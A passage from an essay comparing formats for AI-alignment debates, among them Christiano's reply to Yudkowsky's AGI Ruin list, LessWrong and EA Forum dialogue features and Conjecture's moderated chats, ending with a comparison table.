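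The list also let Christiano separate claims that are easy to confuse. His first disagreement is about Yudkowsky's claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He accepts this, but thinks they can still learn from experiments and failures before then. In his view, the real danger is that nothing forces AI developers to solve alignment before they build AGI, which makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder scientifically. He also rejects the idea of a pivotal act, arguing that aligned AIs could reduce the danger by helping with research and demonstrating the risks, without any single decisive act.

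Near the end of the list, Christiano says that most of these points aren't part of his central hopes for alignment, which helps readers see that refuting one of them wouldn't undermine his optimism. But he lists more than twenty disagreements, which he describes as "mostly stated without argument", so readers learn much more about his beliefs than about his reasons for them.

Christiano also had to guess at answers he could have asked for in a chat. He couldn't tell whether there was "a more realistic picture of AI development" behind Yudkowsky's stories of doom. He wrote that Yudkowsky appeared to expect AIs to improve themselves extremely fast before they could make superhuman contributions to alignment research, and that if this wasn't Yudkowsky's view, some of Yudkowsky's other arguments seemed to be wrong. Their live exchanges had often been slow and inconclusive, but each man could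 at least find out what the other meant.

A reader who shared Christiano's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Christiano on agreement disagreement with Yudkowsky*, thought it expressed their own feelings well. They noticed that it lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's list, and thought such rhetoric helped draw attention to important subjects. Writing separately let each man use his own style, but it also meant that people could see the more dramatic text without ever seeing the reply.

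Numbered claims are easier to re-examine than a chat. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* goes through the AGI Ruin list item by item, so commenters could object to its treatment of particular items. According to item 19, no known training method can make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than its own sensory data. One commenter thought the writer had misunderstood this, and the writer conceded that the section attacked a straw man and agreed to remove it. The writer considered item 12 true but misleading in context, and another commenter objected that such short items were only there to make the basic assumptions explicit. Readers of the list, like readers of the chat logs, still had to guess how much each point mattered to the argument.

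An essay can also go out of date when its author's opinions change. In 2018, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. In the same comments, someone who had just spoken to him reported that he now gave only a 40% chance of a slow takeoff by his own definition. If the report is accurate, he had changed his mind on a central question of the 2021 debate, and readers learned of it second-hand.

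### Dialogues on LessWrong

In October 2023 LessWrong launched a feature that lets a few invited people write a conversation together. *Announcing Dialogues* presents it as an easier way for people to explain how they see the world, because they can address one person instead of everyone who might read the post. The announcement doesn't mention the 2021 logs, but the feature deals with several of the problems that Ngo and Yudkowsky had on Discord.

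Participants can see each other's unfinished messages. One can begin answering a message while the other is still writing it, as long as the other publishes first. The site's team thought this combined the advantages of interrupting with time to finish a thought. With this feature, Ngo and Yudkowsky could have noticed when their messages were about to cross, though it might also have tempted them to answer half-finished arguments.

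The team suggested opening with a position or some questions. Oliver Habryka, who works on the site, recommended starting with a summary of the disagreement if the two participants know each other well, and with questions if they don't. He also advised publishing after three or four substantial exchanges and adding further replies later, so that the text wouldn't grow into "something giant" before anyone had shown an interest. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, one of the first examples, had a notice saying that the exchange wasn't finished and new replies might appear. Its six participants could therefore respond to readers' comments as they continued the exchange.

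This makes each instalment shorter, but not necessarily the whole conversation. LessWrong provides neither a moderator nor a summary, so the participants have to arrange those themselves. A dialogue can still take considerable effort, and one commenter offered to spend five to ten hours on one with a suitable partner. They wanted to go through the basic case for AI risk slowly, without relying on long chains of earlier explanations, which is close to what some readers had found lacking in the first 2021 log.

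Finding a partner was another obstacle. In November 2023 LessWrong added a matching page, which *New LessWrong feature* describes as experimental. Users tick the names of people they would like to talk to, and each choice stays hidden unless it is mutual. The page also shows how often two users have agreed or disagreed. Conjecture had approached people through their organisations, whereas this page pairs people who already want to talk to each other.

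The Effective Altruism Forum adopted dialogues the same month. *Introducing Dialogues Donation Debate Week* says that participants can move their own messages and suggest moving their partner's. In the 2021 conversations, MIRI's editors moved the messages. Any participant can publish the finished text, so the software doesn't include the veto that Conjecture offered. People who worry about what they can say in public would need to agree on a veto beforehand.

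In October 2025 Yudkowsky returned to invented dialogue with "On Fleshling Safety", a debate between two fictional characters that LessWrong's *Dialogue format* page lists as a 79-minute read. He had also used fiction in 2021 to argue against Cotra's biological anchors. An author who writes both sides can stay on the subject and explain each step, but has no real opponent to correct the lines written for the other side.

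Conjecture is the only organiser compared here that names the 2021 conversations as its model. None of the four formats addresses the complaint that the participants typed instead of talking, since all four produce written arguments.

| Format | Procedure | Effort and length | Result | 2021 problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed summary (Karnofsky and Soares) | Slack chat; one man drafts, both revise | Probably more time on the summary than the chat; over 5,000 words | Two possible cruxes and some observations that might change each man's mind | Poor summaries; the sceptic does more of the work |
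| Moderated chat (Conjecture) | Topic agreed first; summary above the transcript; right to refuse publication | About two hours of chat, plus organising and editing | Four discussions, two about to appear in February 2023; project paused | Length; no introduction for readers |
| List and reply (Yudkowsky and Christiano) | Each writes alone | 36-minute list; reply two weeks later | 19 agreements and over 20 disagreements, mostly without argument | Unclear positions; waiting for each other online |
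| LessWrong dialogue | Participants write together and can publish in instalments | Up to the participants | About ten dialogues by the launch; no summary required | Crossed messages; late feedback from readers |
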